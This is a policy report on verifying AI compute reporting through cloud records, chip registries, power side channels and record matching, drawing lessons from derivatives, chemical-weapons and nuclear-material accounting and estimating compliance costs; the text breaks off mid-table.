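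| A company never releases its model | A report on the finished model | An independent provider's reports narrow the gap |
| Nobody declared the facility | The location of the chips | Chip sales narrow the gap; data-center and developer reports share it |

These verdicts follow from what each record contains. Nobody has tested the layers together.

### Developers that own their data centers

Cloud billing records are the best independent evidence of how much computing a developer used, but they exist only if the developer rented the computing from a cloud provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI chips and rates cloud billing records among the few that regulators could use today. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent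 technical way to check them.

This gap is large because Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that their own companies hold, and by Epoch AI's estimates they account for about half of the five leading developers' computing power. Chip sales set only an upper limit on what such a company could have trained.

An inspector could get an independent record by measuring the machines from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, running a finished model, and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time, even for models that were new to it.

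They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the hardest one only 48% to 88% of the time, but an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator using them would need more time or chips.

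The chips have built-in sensors that report similar readings, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls the software could forge them or replay old ones. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem but requires physical access to the machines, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days uses about 32,500 H100s.

One meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested could cover a data center and needs only two power readings a second, but it has so far run only on simulated data. Other work whose power use rises and falls in a similar pattern would also set it off. The method tested with real measurements currently covers only a single chip.

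### Work divided among several providers

When a customer rents from several providers, each provider can keep accurate records and still not know how much computing power the customer uses in total. Chip sellers can't see the total either, since every chip is where it should be. The developer's own report would provide it, but only if the developer files one.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could find most divided workloads by pooling their records. They ran no experiment to test this. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs and that developers want to finish a model within about 18 months. It also assumes that providers can record the hardware, hours and network traffic of each job, can identify their customers, and will share details of large jobs with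 each other or with a regulator.

Under Seferis and Fist's method, software would compare each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. They suggest setting the limit on total operations far below the legal threshold, at 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26, so that the parts of a divided run still exceed the limit.

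The software would then add up all of a customer's possible training jobs, including those run one after another and those that exchanged data while running side by side. If the total or the combined speed were high enough, an inspector would take a closer look. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can add activity but can't reduce the computing that training needs.

This argument is fairly convincing for large customers, but the method could produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a developer staying under it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 operations, the limit would equal roughly 800 to 1,100 H100s at their full rated speed. A company that used that many chips only to serve its users would be flagged too. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they expect few companies to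 be large enough to exceed the limit. But the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so many companies could exceed it.

Better ways of recognizing training would shorten it. Ansari reports that a game-theoretic analysis by the research organization RAND considered signals other than the total number of operations, such as the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, the basic step of most AI computing. According to Ansari, the analysis also notes that know-your-customer checks don't depend on a compute threshold, because they concern who the customer is and what it intends to do.

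In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether such software still works when customers try to fool it. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of NVIDIA chip and recorded nine built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. None of the readings reveals a customer's code or data.

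| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All jobs together | 98.2% classified correctly |
| Training jobs | 98.9% recognized |
| Other jobs | 3.1% wrongly flagged as training |
| Kinds of disguise that the software had not seen | 92.2% classified correctly on average |
| The hardest unfamiliar cases | 43% to 87% classified correctly |

At this rate, a provider with 1,000 customers who weren't training anything would wrongly flag about 31 of them. The experiment used at most eight chips at a time, so it is weak evidence about clusters of thousands. The readings are also more trustworthy in a rented data center, where the provider controls the machines, than in one the developer owns, where Rahman and Tajdari's method would need tamper-resistant chips.

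Rahman and Tajdari think the method that Seferis and Fist propose fails if customers can disguise training from their providers. Their claim seems too strong, because the method also flags jobs for their size alone. Good software for recognizing training would mainly reduce needless inspections.

Pooling has other weaknesses that better software can't fix. It works only if the providers know they are dealing with the same customer, and Seferis and Fist expect the main difficulty to be the political work of getting different countries to share records. They also identify one technical failure case, a training run whose parts need almost no contact with each other. They considered this unlikely for the largest models because the experiments they knew of used only four sites with eight chips each.

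### Chips sold before reporting began

A new reporting duty usually covers sales from a certain date onward, and by then owners already hold millions of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of these chips to be declared when the system starts, but the undeclared ones would still have to be found.

Even a very successful declaration could leave a lot of computing power undeclared. If owners declared 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, the other 1% would be 202,000, enough for six runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if one operator controlled all of them. This undeclared stock would not grow if the registry captured every later sale, but the chips would take years to wear out.

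Data-center reports narrow this gap because an operator would have to list old chips along with new ones. Sellers can also help if they still have invoices and serial numbers from earlier years, though those records often identify only the first buyer.

New security features would do little for the chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that reliably measure their own computing, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years. On that schedule, regulators would depend on other methods for five and a half to eight years after the work began. An external probe such as the one Gargiulo and Kulp used is more useful here because it doesn't require changing the chip.

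### Models that stay inside the company

A company can train a model and use it only for its own research or products. Several current reporting duties apply when a company sells or publishes a model, so a large run might never trigger them. California requires summaries of risks from internal use, but the summaries don't have to include the size of the run.

If the company rents its chips, the provider's usage records narrow this gap by showing that the company used enough computing to train a large model. A regulator could then ask why no model appeared. If the company owns its data center, its own usage report has the same gap, and the chip seller's records again give only an upper limit on how much computing it used.

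More of the evidence has to come from inside the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a future international ban on some kinds of AI research. For companies that declare themselves to inspectors, these methods include full-time auditors, automated review of the company's code, and records the company must disclose on request. Several employees from different divisions could also regularly sign statements that no banned work is under way.

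Inspectors could also test a company's models for unexplained gains in ability. If a released model were much better than its declared training could account for, they might suspect that an undeclared model had helped to produce it. A better algorithm could have the same effect, so the result would justify little more than further questions.

Scher ranked these methods informally by cost and benefit, without testing them. Scher designed them for a treaty that bans research, so they would be far more intrusive than anything companies now face. Record-keeping and signed statements would be the easiest to add to an ordinary reporting law.

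Some important work would escape all three layers anyway. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these advances with less than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. That amount of compute is a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A duty to report large training runs isn't meant to cover such experiments, but they can make later training runs much more efficient.

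### Facilities that nobody declared

Reports from data centers and developers can't reveal a facility whose operator files nothing. Of the three layers, only chip sales can help a regulator find such a facility, because the operator had to get the chips from somewhere. How much they help depends on how many chips the regulator can trace, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for.

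Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: watching chips in known facilities, making sure new chips reach those facilities, and finding hidden facilities. For each task, they ask how small a facility can become before enforcement fails. They expect the first two to remain possible as facilities shrink, although at higher cost, because inspectors can watch each known chip separately and new chips come from a handful of suppliers. Finding hidden facilities gets harder, because smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

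| Facility size, H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 90 days | Estimated data centers of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.1 × 10^25 | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.1 × 10^24 | Between 335 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The estimates include only buildings that researchers already recognize as data centers, whatever their purpose. Electricity records don't separate AI from other uses well either. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws a steady 10 megawatts, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts.

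Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10-megawatt limit for satellite images from a test of software that recognizes data centers. The software found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the software would find facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers.

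Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. A facility at the top of that range could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Their assessment of hidden facilities is an expert judgment, and they acknowledge that research on concealment is thin.

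Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that developers could spread a large training run over many sites that are each too small to need registering. Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends four.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
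| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

A registry is especially useful here because distributed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total. More chips also require more people to buy, install and maintain them, and any of those people might report the training run. Rahman proposes paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend the idea to undeclared training runs.

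Under the memory rule, Rahman would register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, as well as clusters above the 16-H100 limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an undeclared 10^25 FLOP run by about half, while ordinary research workstations would stay exempt. Investigators could also check financial records, since private purchases of this size are hard to keep out of them.

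These ratings are Rahman's judgment rather than test results, but they suggest that chip records matter most for the smallest sites, since cloud and developer reports have the same gap there.

### Why a fixed threshold covers less each year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Suppose that training a model to a certain level of ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that this trend continues.

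| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,500 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

California's threshold of 10^26 would stop covering new models with this ability almost at once, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 would do so after about two years and one month. The facility would drop below the 10,000 H100-equivalents that satellites can reliably find after about 13 months. Rahman also uses an estimate that, as chips improve, a dollar buys about 1.37 times as much computing each year. Combined with the fall in the computing needed, this would cut the hardware cost of the same ability by a factor of about four a year.

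Ansari notes that more developers cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP over time, because the computing used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. Some researchers Ansari cites therefore want the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. This would spare companies whose models are no longer among the most advanced, but it would also exempt models with abilities that the law was written to cover.

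Lowering the threshold has the opposite problem, because far more companies, and probably some universities, would have to report. To keep covering the same abilities, the EU would have to divide its threshold by three every year. After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which 120 H100s can reach in 90 days. Seferis and Fist propose that experts review the thresholds regularly. Ansari points out that the AI Act allows updates but has no automatic formula for them.

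A second layer shares this gap if it uses the same threshold. Cloud companies that report only customers above 10^26 FLOP would miss the same models as developers who report only runs above 10^26. A chip registry is less vulnerable because it can record every AI chip, regardless of how much computing a dangerous model needs. Regulators would still have to find unregistered chips, which becomes harder as the number needed to train such a model falls. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about export controls, which can buy time but may not contain a technology permanently.

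## How matching has worked in derivatives, chemicals and nuclear material

Regulators in other fields have long compared separately made records. In the European Union, both sides of a derivatives trade report it. Governments that buy and sell certain chemicals each declare the shipments, and nuclear plants compare the amount of plutonium recorded in their books with the amount they can measure. All three systems have produced many mismatches.

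### Two reports on every trade

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Since 2014, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) has required the parties to report each new contract by the end of the next working day. They send their reports to trade repositories, companies that store the data and pass it to regulators. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the repositories, and national authorities supervise the firms that report.

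The repositories first pair the two reports that belong to the same contract, then match them by comparing terms such as the price or the end date. According to ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2021* (2022), pairing uses only three fields: the reporting party, the other party and an ID for the trade. If a bank and an airline agree on a fuel contract, but the bank enters the trade ID as A-1047 and the airline enters 1047, the repository can't pair their reports, even if every other detail agrees.

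Such failures were very common at first. ESMA released the earliest official match rate, 40%, after a freedom of information request from the trade publication Risk.net (*Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*). Cappitech, which sells reporting services, cites ESMA figures showing that repositories could pair 40% of reports in February 2020 and 53% in January 2021. The rate reached about 60% by the end of 2021, but ESMA still called that unsatisfactory for a comparison of three fields.

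| Date | Reports without a partner |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 60% |
| January 2021 | 47% |
| End of 2021 | About 40% |
| Mid-2024 | About 30% |
| End of 2025 | 10–12% |

The last two figures come from ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). The EU changed the reporting format in April 2024, so these figures may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones.

Getting the contents of two reports to agree is harder than pairing them. Under a similar regulation for securities lending, repositories could pair about 60% of reports at the end of 2021, but the reconciliation rate was only about 40% for loan details and 30% for collateral.

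ESMA lists several causes of failed pairing. The parties may not have agreed on a trade ID, or one of them may have misidentified the other. They may also disagree about how many reports a contract requires, and some firms report too much or too little.

Sometimes there is no second report to match. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) found that, on any given date in 2020, between 3.2 and 3.7 million open contracts had been reported by one firm but apparently not by the other. That was 8% to 9% of the open contracts that should have had two reports. Some reports had no match because a firm had reported more than the law required or because EU countries defined derivatives differently, and others because the second firm had failed to report. ESMA could not say how many contracts fell into each group.

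After Brexit, the number dropped to about 500,000 because British firms no longer had to report to the EU. If a French company failed to report a contract with a London bank, no second report would reveal the omission. ESMA concluded that non-reporting had become harder to detect. An AI regulator would have the same problem if a developer rented chips from a provider outside its jurisdiction.

### What raised the match rate

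ESMA now also checks whether two firms report the same number of open contracts with each other. ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025) describes the test for individual trades as a count of trades that only one side has reported. A separate test covers positions, which combine several trades into one. According to ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025), discrepancies affected 33.91% of trades and 55.16% of positions at the end of May 2024. By December these shares had fallen to 20.5% and 22.17%, and a year later both were around 10% to 12%.

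ESMA attributes much of the improvement to common formats and identifiers. Firms now file every report in the same computer-readable format, and an international product code identifies contracts that have no standard securities number. Some of the improvement probably came from firms getting used to the new system, since the May 2024 figures date from only a month after it began.

Regulators also contacted the firms with the worst data. ESMA asked 18 national authorities to approach 86 firms about 228 reporting problems, excluding those the authorities had identified as false alarms. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half for 149 of the 228 problems (65%).

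Targeting a few firms works because one firm can distort a repository's data. In the summer of 2020, misreporting by a single firm significantly inflated the number of open equity contracts at one repository. The same approach should suit AI, where a few providers and developers account for most of the largest training runs.

If two firms report different numbers of contracts, ESMA still can't tell in advance which one made the mistake. When the firms are in different countries, two national authorities may have to investigate. A mismatch between the reports of a chip seller in California and a data center in Malaysia would need the same kind of cooperation, but there would be no body like ESMA to organize it.

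Regulators can also reduce mismatches by comparing fewer fields or allowing some difference between values. In its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), ESMA sees room to stop comparing the name of a contract's underlying index, because firms enter it as free text and can write the same name differently. It is also monitoring the effect of its tolerances, the amounts by which two numbers may differ and still count as a match. Dropping an index name from the comparison is fairly safe, but a tolerance for computing totals that is wide enough to allow for honest differences in utilization could also hide a training run.

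The EU has also made some firms report for both sides. A bank that trades with a small company outside the financial sector already files both reports and is legally responsible for them. The company only has to supply correct details that the bank can't be expected to have. ESMA wants to extend this to all non-financial companies when they trade with financial firms. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of the firms with a duty to report but account for less than 10% of reported trades.

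When one bank files both reports of a trade, they will nearly always agree, so the match rate can rise without the data becoming more accurate. ESMA would end the repositories' comparison in these cases, and acknowledges that firms' own accuracy checks would then matter more. It decided against moving entirely to one-sided reporting because authorities would lose independent information they use to check whether the data is consistent and complete. A rule that let cloud providers file on behalf of developers would involve the same trade-off.

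Chips already have serial numbers, so the seller and the data center don't have to agree on an ID, which removes one of the main causes of failed pairing. But a chip may pass through several resellers before a data center records it months later, whereas the parties to a derivative sign the same contract at the same time.

Computing time is closer to derivatives in this respect, because the provider and the developer sign the same rental contract. If both reports included the contract number and the chip-hours billed, a computer could match them easily. But the total FLOP would still be an estimate, and a developer that copied the hours from its invoice would add no independent evidence.

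### Chemicals that cross a border

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers many chemicals that also have ordinary industrial uses. Member countries declare their yearly imports and exports of these chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. In its guidance to governments, the OPCW (2022) calls the difference a "transfer discrepancy" if it exceeds the chemical's yearly declaration threshold.

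Countries' declarations of larger chemical transfers mostly don't match. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* cites OPCW figures for 2019, when countries declared 1,603 transfers of chemicals on the second and third of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists. Of the 817 transfers above the declaration thresholds, 581 (71%) had discrepancies, involving 92 countries. The rates in earlier years were similar.

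Differences in how countries collect their figures seem to be an important cause of the discrepancies, since the WTO says member countries have tried to reduce them by harmonizing how they report imports and exports. A shipment that leaves one country on December 28 and arrives in another on January 6 can appear in the two countries' declarations for different years. One government may count goods that pass through a free port as imports while another treats them as goods in transit. A government that collects its figures from chemical manufacturers may miss imports by a trading company.

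When the figures disagree, the OPCW asks the governments to find out why and gives them a form for their reply. A 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* added guidance on communicating about these cases. The work is slow because the declarations list national totals for each chemical rather than individual shipments. If one country declares 100 tonnes of exports and the other declares 60 tonnes of imports, the missing 40 tonnes could be one large shipment or ten small ones.

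A list of serial numbers would spare a regulator of AI chips much of this work. Chips also stay intact, whereas a factory may mix or use up a chemical soon after it arrives. But a total in H100-equivalents would have the same weakness as a total in tonnes, and shipments around the end of the year would still cause mismatches. For computing time, a provider and a developer would have only totals to compare, as governments do for chemicals.

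### Why plutonium accounts don't balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power plants and other peaceful uses into weapons. Plants regularly take stock of their material and calculate how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* has a separate term, the shipper/receiver difference, for a gap between the amount one plant says it sent and the amount another says it received. This is the closest equivalent to a gap between the number of chips a seller says it delivered and the number a data center says it received.

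The IAEA judges how much a gap matters by comparing it with a significant quantity, roughly the smallest amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium, according to the IAEA Bulletin, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that these amounts are about eight times too high, which would put the plutonium figure at about 1 kg.

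Even 8 kg is very little compared with what passes through a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Much of the material is in liquid form, in tanks and pipes, so the staff have to estimate the amount from volumes and samples. If a plant handles eight tonnes a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is ten significant quantities:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg = 10 × 8 kg

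Inspectors could reliably detect only a much larger loss. Suppose the yearly balance has a standard deviation of 80 kg, the errors are normally distributed, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a theft with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The missing amount would then have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 263 kg, which is enough for about 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

Taking stock every month helps because the plant handles only about 667 kg in that time. A 1% error is then 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But a thief could take 2 kg a month without being reliably detected. If each month's error is independent, the errors partly cancel and come to about 23 kg over a year. If the same badly calibrated instrument reads 1% too high every month, they add up to the full 80 kg.

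In January 2003, Japanese officials disclosed that plutonium from the Tokai reprocessing plant totaled 206 kg less than expected. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg since 1977 and that an official attributed most of the gap to measurement problems and miscalculations. The gap was about 3% of the total, but it was enough for 25 bombs. It averaged about 8 kg a year, or one significant quantity. According to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003), the government ruled out illicit removal.

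In 2005, the British plant at Sellafield could not account for nearly 66 pounds (30 kg) of plutonium. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said the amount was within international standards and there was no evidence of a real loss (Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*). BNFL, the British nuclear fuel company, said such figures come from uncertain measurements and show gains in some years and losses in others, as edie reported.

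The gains support BNFL's explanation, because random errors should go in both directions and a thief would cause only losses. A gap that grows to 206 kg over 25 years is harder to explain by chance. It suggests that either the plant was losing plutonium or the estimates were consistently wrong, and the books alone can't show which.

Some imbalance is unavoidable, as even the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, accepts in its *Data*. Inspectors therefore collect evidence that doesn't depend on the plant's accounts. They take their own samples, seal containers, and install cameras where someone could remove material. A seal can show that nobody has opened a container since the last visit. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded nothing unusual, inspectors have more reason to believe that a 30 kg gap is a measurement error.

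The IAEA also analyzes how someone might divert material and plans its inspections separately for each type of plant. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that this may not be enough at plants with very large flows of material, and that such plants should be banned unless there are highly credible assurances about all significant diversions.

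Computing time is hard to account for in much the same way as plutonium in a tank. If 10^25 FLOP is the amount that matters, a 1% error would hide a run of that size at a site with 325,000 H100s working for 90 days at 40% utilization, and a 5% error would hide one at a site with 65,000. The largest developers would therefore be the hardest to check. Monthly balances for each cluster would help if the errors were random, but not if the regulator's assumption about utilization was wrong every month.

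Computing time is in one way even harder to check than plutonium, because it can't be measured again later. A plant can empty its tanks and remeasure the contents, but a regulator checking last month's computing would have to rely on logs made at the time or on its own instruments, such as a power probe, which would serve the same purpose as the inspectors' cameras. Chips are much easier to check, because inspectors can go and look for missing ones.

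### How often a mismatch revealed a violation

Most of the mismatches with a known explanation came from clerical errors, differences in definition or measurement problems. But the official figures don't show what share of all mismatches had these causes, or how many came from deliberate concealment.

| System | Mismatches | What the authorities found |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 228 reporting problems at 86 firms | 149 shrank by at least half within a year |
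| Chemicals | 581 of 817 large transfers in 2019 | The totals don't separate errors from undeclared shipments |
| Plutonium at Tokai | 206 kg | Officials blamed mostly measurement and miscalculation |
| Plutonium at Sellafield | Nearly 30 kg | The authority found no evidence of a real loss |

Firms have a duty to report derivatives correctly, so even a clerical error can break the law, but penalties are rare. ESMA counted two sanctions or other measures for breaches of EMIR's reporting duty in 2024, including one fine of €90,000, and seven in 2023. These counts cover all such breaches, whether or not a mismatch revealed them. The low numbers might mean that most errors were honest, or that national authorities would rather get data corrected than punish firms.

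The explanations for the plutonium gaps came from governments and the nuclear industry, which had an interest in reassuring the public. These explanations are plausible given the size of the measurement errors, but those errors would also make a small theft very hard to notice.

Comparing records has exposed at least one serious violation. In 1992, IAEA inspectors chemically analyzed samples they had taken in North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea could not adjust the inspectors' results to fit its declaration.

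EMIR had about 35 million open records in 2025, so even a discrepancy rate of 10% to 12% leaves roughly four million mismatched records, far too many to investigate one by one. It took the EU nearly 12 years to get the rate that low. A new system for AI chips would cover far fewer companies and could use serial numbers from the start, but the first mismatches it found would probably still come more from bad data than from hidden training runs.

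## What overlapping reports cost

Companies pay to gather the facts and fill in the forms. When two companies' reports disagree, people at both companies and at the regulator also have to find out why, even if the cause is a typing error. Most figures for these costs are agencies' forecasts or researchers' estimates, and they cover different parts of the work.

### Official estimates of paperwork

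US agencies have to estimate how long a form will take before they can require companies to fill it in. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates 29.7 minutes for its general license application form, which covers every kind of controlled product. By law, such estimates should include the time spent gathering the information. An application to send H200s to China also needs a laboratory test, a list of remote users and a count of US shipments, so it probably takes longer than the estimate.

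BIS's estimate for its mandatory business surveys under the Defense Production Act may be a better guide. According to a Federal Register notice, BIS expects 28,000 companies to spend 8 to 14 hours on each response. Its total of 308,000 hours a year equals the number of companies multiplied by 11 hours, the midpoint of that range.

The notice lists the annual cost to the public as zero, presumably because that figure covers purchases such as equipment, not staff time. At an assumed $100 an hour, the staff time would cost $30.8 million, or $1,100 per company. BIS asks the public to comment on whether its time estimate is accurate.

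The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters relied on the same law. If each report had also taken 11 hours, a developer would have spent 44 hours a year on them. That may be far too low, since engineers, lawyers and security staff would all have to approve each report. But even ten times as much work would cost only $44,000 a year, compared with at least $350 million to rent the chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP at 2023 prices. For the largest developers, confidentiality is therefore a stronger objection to these reports than paperwork.

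The European Commission's 2021 cost assessment for the AI Act is little help in estimating the cost of the EU's compute notification, because it covered the original proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added the notification duty later.

### What companies and their lawyers expect

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2024) asks BIS to consider the harm from complexity and uncertainty, as well as the burden of compliance. An estimate of hours per form easily misses that harm, because much of the work is finding out whether a company needs to file at all.

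Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count the sites as one under the November 2026 rule on remote access. The law firm also says some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data-center deals are contestable, so companies may have to review old contracts as well as new ones. Foreign manufacturers can't avoid these questions by showing that US chips make up only a small part of their product, as they can under some other export rules.

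Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. This could also be expensive, because chips in one group might sit idle while customers of the other group wait. Estimates of paperwork costs would not include this expense.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recommends that data-center operators, exporters and chip factories update their compliance procedures. Some have only 90 days to meet the new requirements.

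The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, could add work by giving BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled technology. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the bill could substantially increase the compliance burden on cloud companies. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, expects that companies will need stricter customer checks and documents for each transaction.

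The chip association's members sell the products that BIS restricts, and law firms sell advice on the restrictions, so both have reasons to emphasize the burden. Their lists of tasks are more reliable than their descriptions of how heavy the burden is, since anyone can compare the tasks with the text of the rule. Companies may still submit their own figures in comments on the November rule.

The government can also raise these costs without changing any rules. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) says the Commerce Department is concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry. A company that can't get a quick answer from BIS will probably pay a lawyer for one, or turn down a lawful customer to be safe.

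None of these figures or warnings is a measured cost. BIS could measure the cost fairly cheaply by asking the first companies that file under the November rule to record their hours, with time spent investigating customers kept separate from time spent on forms.

### Investigating a customer and reporting the result

Duplicated investigations and duplicated forms have very different costs and benefits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule requires "robust due diligence", which may lead several companies to trace the owners of the same business.

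Suppose tracing a customer's owners takes 40 hours and writing up the result for one agency takes three. These numbers are invented, but investigating should normally take much longer than filling in the form.

| Arrangement | Total hours | Separate investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies each investigate and file one report | 129 | 3 |
| One company investigates and files with three agencies | 49 | 1 |
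| One company investigates and files once, and the agencies share the report | 43 | 1 |

Sharing one report among three agencies saves six hours out of 49, and the agencies still rely on the same investigation as before. Replacing three investigations with one saves at least 80 hours, so companies have much more reason to ask for a single investigation. But if each investigation independently misses 20% of false customers, the share that goes undetected rises from 0.8% with three investigations to 20% with only one.

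This loss is smaller, or even zero, if all three companies accept the same ownership papers. A government could have one company search the corporate registers and share the result, so that the expensive search happens only once. The seller would still check where it delivered the chips, and the provider would still check who pays for them and how many hours they run, since each has evidence the others lack.

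Some extra investigations do produce new evidence. Before the 2025 rule on chip factories and packaging companies, factories had difficulty detecting customers who misrepresented a chip's performance, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to see for itself. The rule gave the companies more work, but BIS no longer had to rely only on the customers' word.

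Automated screening makes investigations cheaper but can make them less independent. Avellar and Grunewald recommend commercial platforms that search corporate filings for links to restricted companies, because manual searches take so much work. They warn that a platform with incomplete or outdated data may miss a well-hidden owner. If a chip seller and a cloud provider subscribe to the same platform, they pay for two checks that can both miss the same owner. BIS could watch for this by requiring each report to name the platform used.

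### Why small providers pay more

A cloud provider needs software, legal advice and trained staff before it can check its first customer, and many of these costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one. Other costs grow with the number of customers.

A provider with 760 H100s, roughly the November rule's threshold, would earn about $13.3 million a year if it rented them all out year-round at $2 per chip-hour. If its compliance program cost $500,000 a year plus $1,000 for each customer, it would pay $520,000 with 20 customers, or 3.9% of its revenue.

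A provider with 100,000 H100s would earn about $1.75 billion at the same price. With 2,000 customers, it would pay $2.5 million, or 0.14% of its revenue. That is almost five times what the small provider would spend, but about a twenty-seventh as much per dollar of revenue.

A threshold reduces this difference only if small companies can easily tell that they are below it. A provider with 500 H100s and no link to any other site knows that it can't supply 12 million TPP. A provider with 1,000 has to find out who owns its customers, even if they all turn out to be Canadian.

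Small providers might respond by turning away foreign customers or selling their business to a larger company. Either would leave fewer independent providers, so the regulator would have fewer independent records despite having more paperwork. A sale could also give companies that develop AI control of more data centers.

### What the regulator pays

The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, which must pay for all of the agency's work on exports, not only AI chips. The November rule adds to that work because the Commerce Department promises to monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may add countries to the five that need licenses.

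The time spent following up mismatches depends mostly on data quality. Suppose a provider and a developer both report on the same 200 large rental contracts every quarter, which makes 800 comparisons a year. Suppose also that each mismatch takes a government analyst 40 hours to resolve and each company 20.

| Share of comparisons that fail | Mismatches a year | Government hours | Company hours |
|---|---|---|---|
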